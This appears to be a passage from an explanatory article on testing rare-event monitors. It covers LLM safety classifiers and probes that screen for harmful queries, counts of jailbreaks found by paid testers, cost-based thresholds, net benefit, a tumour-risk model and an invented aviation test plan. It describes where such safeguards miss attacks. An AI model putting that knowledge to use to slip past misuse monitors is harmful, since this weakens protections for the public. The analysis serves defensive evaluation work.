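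Paid testers provide more realistic positives because they try to get past the system, but their results do not measure recall in deployment. In about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newer system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that got harmful answers to most of a set of test questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. The newer system may well be safer, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time.

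Harmless examples made for a test can make a classifier look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that flags harmful text, used harmless messages designed to resemble harmful ones. In three categories, the false-alarm rates implied that 18–36% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, which contains fewer difficult cases. In three other categories, the service raised no false alarms, but each category had only 115 to 118 harmless English messages, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%.

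The real event rate is also largely unknown. To measure it, developers would have to label random conversations, and at ten per million a sample of 100,000 would contain about one dangerous conversation. The rate can change quickly, for instance when a new model becomes useful for attacks or when people whose requests are blocked try again with different wording. The ten per million in the examples above is an assumption, so the precision figures based on it are only illustrations.

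### Reviewing alarms in two stages

Low precision matters less if an alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's newer system, a linear probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During the month-long test, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Per million queries, the larger classifier would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If ten of the million were dangerous and both stages caught them all, precision would be 0.02% after the first stage and 2% after the second.

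Users do not notice the 54,500 queries that the second stage clears, so the first threshold can be low enough to catch most attacks. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes had much better recall at false-alarm rates of 20–40%. Those rates would be intolerable if every alarm led to a refusal, but they might be acceptable for a first filter.

The second stage cannot recover a dangerous conversation that the first misses. If the probe catches 90% of attacks and the larger classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Using both scores in the final decision can reduce the number of attacks that the probe flags but the second stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining their scores stopped more attacks than either alone.

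Kramár and colleagues instead used a probe to classify the clear positives and clear negatives, and sent only the uncertain cases, less than 10% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

People could then review the remaining alarms. At five minutes each, 500 alarms would take about 42 hours a day, which is feasible for a small team. Reviewers could also look for users who set off repeated alarms, as Anthropic suggests. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a harmless user who sent 100 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one alarm but only a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more. In practice, false alarms cluster by user, because a chemist, for example, asks many questions about chemistry. The users with the most alarms would therefore include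 specialists doing legitimate work.

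## Designing and reporting a test that counts the misses

Every threshold implies a judgement about how many false alarms one caught event is worth. If developers agree on that number before the test, they can derive the threshold from it, and readers can see what the results assume.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let C_miss be the harm of missing an event and C_fa the harm of a false alarm. Assume that the monitor's probabilities are calibrated and that correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has a probability *q* of being an event, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_fa, while silence has an expected cost of *q* × C_miss. The alarm costs less when *q* is greater than:

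C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 9 times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. The common default of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally harmful.

The formula omits the event rate because a calibrated probability already reflects it. The rule therefore fails for a model trained on balanced data unless the developers correct its scores.

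C_miss should include only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. In the Munich trials, a go-around warning at 2 nautical miles came too late to change anything, so missing a go-around at that distance caused no additional harm, however dangerous the go-around was.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery, so they accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer.

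They reject choosing the threshold that maximises informedness. As in the zombie simulation, this method makes the weight of a miss depend on the event rate instead of the harm the miss does.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same cost ratio to score a model. For *N* cases and a threshold *t*:

net benefit = hits/*N* − (false alarms/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one hit. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero. A useful monitor has to have a higher net benefit than both this monitor and one that raises an alarm for every case.

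Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.443. Extensive surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428. By comparison, the model would have spared 296 women unnecessary extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. A 10% threshold treats one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so sparing 296 women offsets about 33 missed cancers, more than the 20 it missed.

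A model with a higher AUC can have a lower net benefit. Suppose two models each score 100,000 cases, of which 300 are events:

- Model A puts 1,000 cases in a high-risk group with 60 events, 19,000 in a middle group with 210 events, and 80,000 in a low-risk group with 30.
- Model B puts 1,000 cases in a high-risk group with 150 events, and the other 99,000 in a low-risk group with the remaining 150.

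Each model predicts a probability for every case equal to the event rate in that case's group, so both are perfectly calibrated. Model A's AUC is 0.87 and Model B's is 0.75. The table gives net benefit per 100,000 cases, where one hit is worth 1.

| | Miss = 49 false alarms (threshold 2%) | Miss = 199 false alarms (threshold 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: hits | 60 | 270 |
| Model A: false alarms | 940 | 19,730 |
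| **Model A: net benefit** | **41** | **171** |
| Model B: hits | 150 | 150 |
| Model B: false alarms | 850 | 850 |
| **Model B: net benefit** | **133** | **146** |
| Alarm for every case: net benefit | −1,735 | −201 |

At a threshold of 2%, both models raise 1,000 alarms, but Model B catches two and a half times as many events. Model A's higher AUC comes mostly from its middle group, where the probability of an event is only 1.1%. At a threshold of 0.5%, those cases set off alarms too, and Model A has the higher net benefit. Staff would then have to check 20,000 alarms instead of 1,000, so Model A has this advantage only if they have time to check them all.

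### When people disagree about the costs

Many people object to putting a number on a death or a crash. A patient, a hospital manager and an insurer may choose very different numbers, and a precise-looking net benefit can hide that disagreement.

Leaving the threshold at 50% or picking the one with the best F1 still implies a ratio, so evaluators make this judgement even when they don't name one.

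Researchers can report results for a range of ratios instead of a single value. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 unnecessary extensive operations per cancer. The model had a higher net benefit than either default policy over the whole range, so the clinicians could agree that it was useful without agreeing on a threshold. A graph of net benefit over such a range is called a decision curve.

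A range of ratios can also show exactly what people disagree about. Model B is the better choice if a miss is as bad as 50 or 100 false alarms, but Model A is better above about 157. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 157. If they don't, the test results can't settle which model to use, and whoever is responsible for the service has to make the decision openly.

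Nikolopoulos suggests inferring an institution's tolerance for false alarms from its past policies, its capacity or its stated losses. This gives a starting point when nobody will specify one, although past policy may have been wrong.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities cannot be expected to score better than one with the correct probabilities. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

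*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) recommends reporting AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the event. It advises against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient, PR-AUC and partial AUC. An earlier version of the paper made the same recommendations.

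ADNEX shows why it matters whether a measure is proper. Its probabilities were too low for these patients, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, more women were above the 10% threshold, so recall rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76 and accuracy from 79% to 69%, so a developer using either measure would have kept the version with the less accurate probabilities. Net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

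Recall and precision also fail the first criterion. A model can reach perfect recall by flagging everyone, so recall alone is a poor target. Van Calster and colleagues still accept recall and specificity as descriptive measures if researchers report both. A safety test needs to report at least these two, because net benefit alone does not show how many events the monitor missed.

#### The disagreement over F1

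Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) are more tolerant of F1 in *Metrics Reloaded*. Their guidance on evaluating image-analysis software came from a consortium of 73 experts, who reached agreement through nine surveys and five workshops. Users describe their problem, including how rare the event is and which errors are worse, and then follow a decision tree to a set of metrics.

One of their examples supports using F1 in screening. A system finds almost all of the rare positives, and about half of its alarms are correct. Its recall and specificity are both close to 1, which makes it look nearly perfect, while a normalised version of expected cost makes it look no better than guessing. Only F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient match the intuition that the system is good but not perfect, because both take precision into account.

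The example is a good argument for reporting precision but a weak one for reporting F1. Readers learn more from "half of the alarms are correct" than from an F1 of 0.67, because a system that misses half of the events and raises no false alarms would have the same F1.

The two groups disagree less than their views on F1 suggest. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein and colleagues also recommend net benefit or expected cost, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, when users know the costs of errors. They suggest F-scores mainly for systems whose decision thresholds are not based on costs. Van Calster and four of his co-authors also helped write that paper.

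Researchers disagree on whether to fix recall in advance. Maier-Hein and colleagues allow developers to set a target, such as 95% recall, and report another metric at the threshold that meets it. Jaspers and colleagues did this in the RARE25 challenge, and they call such figures essential when reported with their uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues object that requiring 90% recall has no basis in decision theory, because the threshold needed to reach it depends on the model and the event rate.

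Fixing recall at 90% worked well for ranking the RARE25 entries, but it would be a poor way to set the threshold for a clinic because it doesn't take into account how many false alarms are acceptable. At that recall, the best entry raised about 27 false alarms per hit.

### Checklists and the faults they expose

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) offer a 32-item checklist in *REFORMS* for research in any field that uses machine learning. The 19 authors include Vandewiele, who traced the errors in the preterm-birth studies. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give 27 items for medical prediction models in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*. They avoid the ambiguous word "validation" and call the final test set "evaluation data".

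The table matches common faults with the information that would expose them.

| Fault | Information needed | Requested by |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially balanced test set | Number of cases in each class, for each part of the data | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Oversampling before the split | Proof that preparation steps used only training data | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Same person in training and test data | How the split kept related records together | Kapoor and colleagues, Collins and colleagues |
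| Model chosen on test data | Separate data for tuning, selection and evaluation | Collins and colleagues |
| High AUC but many misses | All four counts at the chosen threshold | Maier-Hein and colleagues |
| Inflated probabilities | Calibration plot | Van Calster and colleagues |
| Recall based on a few events | Confidence intervals | Kapoor and colleagues, Van Calster and colleagues |

Kapoor and colleagues also ask researchers to distinguish the number of people from the number of rows. Readers could then see, for example, that a test with 600 rows included only 30 people.

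A checklist makes faults easier to see but does not prevent them. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately take no side in disputes about methods, and they accept unrepresentative data for some purposes if authors explain the limitation. An author could therefore answer every item honestly and still report an F1 score from a balanced test set as the main result.

Checklists seem to change what authors provide. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The share rose to over 75% after the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended sharing them, although sharing might have increased anyway.

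Promising to share data later is much less useful than publishing it. Researchers requested the data for 1,792 biomedical papers that offered it on request, and did not receive it for 93% of them. Van Calster and colleagues published the predicted risk and outcome for each of their 894 patients, so readers can calculate any metric at any threshold.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation to match the EU's AI Act. It published its proposed specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation ran for three months and covered AI that assists people or teams with them. The proposal covers supervised learning, the method behind most rare-event classifiers, but not yet generative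 AI.

The first proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

NASA slides from 2021 list complete and representative data, for both training and verification, among the main aims of EASA's first guidelines. In a later discussion paper, EASA describes "AI assurance" as evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operating conditions. AI assurance includes controls on how developers select and label data, tests of robustness, and monitoring of performance.

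Even representative data may contain too few rare events for a useful test, so a regulator who wants evidence about misses also has to specify how many events of each dangerous kind the test must contain.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. Test results apply only to the version tested, so a monitor that kept learning would need repeated tests. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint effort to write a technical standard for machine learning in aviation.

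### A worked test plan

Suppose an airport handles 500 approaches a day, and 3 in every 1,000 end in a go-around. A developer has four years of records and wants to test a monitor that warns the tower of a likely go-around when an aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway.

The developer trains the model on the first two years of data, uses the third to choose between models, calibrate the probabilities and check the threshold, and keeps the fourth as the test set. Splitting by date keeps flights from the same storm in the same set, and a full year covers every season. The model may use only information that the tower would have had at the time.

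The test includes all 182,500 approaches from the fourth year, about 550 of them go-arounds, which preserves the natural class ratio. Reviewers look for go-arounds in the tracks of all flights, not only those that set off an alarm, and sort the go-arounds by cause without seeing the model's scores. Ambiguous cases stay in the test, and the developer reports how much the results change if their labels are reversed.

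Before the test, controllers, pilots and the airport agree that missing a go-around is about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 10%. Some of them would say 4 times and others 19, so the developer will also report results at thresholds of 20% and 5%. They also agree that the tower can handle at most three alarms a day, and that the lower end of the interval for recall must be at least 30%. The developer records these decisions, freezes the model and runs the test once.

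The results below are invented. At the 10% threshold, the monitor catches 220 of the 550 go-arounds and raises 280 false alarms.

| Cause of go-around | Total | Caught | Missed | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach | 250 | 130 | 120 | 52% (46–58%) |
| Aircraft ahead too close | 180 | 72 | 108 | 40% (33–48%) |
| Sudden change in wind | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% (12–30%) |
| Blocked runway | 40 | 2 | 38 | 5% (1–17%) |
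| **All** | **550** | **220** | **330** | **40% (36–44%)** |

The tower would receive about 1.4 alarms a day, and 44% of them would be correct. The intervals assume that go-arounds are independent, but many come in clusters. If clustering halved the effective number of events, the interval for overall recall would widen to about 34–46%, which still meets the requirement.

The next table covers the range of cost ratios. Net benefit is for the whole year, in units of one hit.

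| Miss = | Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms per day | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 180 | 370 | 40 | 0.6 | 170 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 220 | 330 | 280 | 1.4 | 189 |
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 280 | 270 | 1,080 | 3.7 | 223 |

Net benefit is above zero in every row, so the monitor is better than giving no warnings at any cost ratio the group considered plausible. The rows use different ratios, so comparing their net benefits does not show which threshold is best. At the 5% threshold, the monitor would also exceed the limit of three alarms a day.

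The monitor passes the test at 10%, but it misses 38 of the 40 go-arounds caused by a blocked runway. The developer should report these misses next to the overall recall, and controllers should not assume the runway is clear just because there is no alarm.

The developer might then add data on runway vehicles and retrain the model. Because the test results prompted that change, the fourth year is no longer an independent test, and the new version must be tested on a fifth year of flights.
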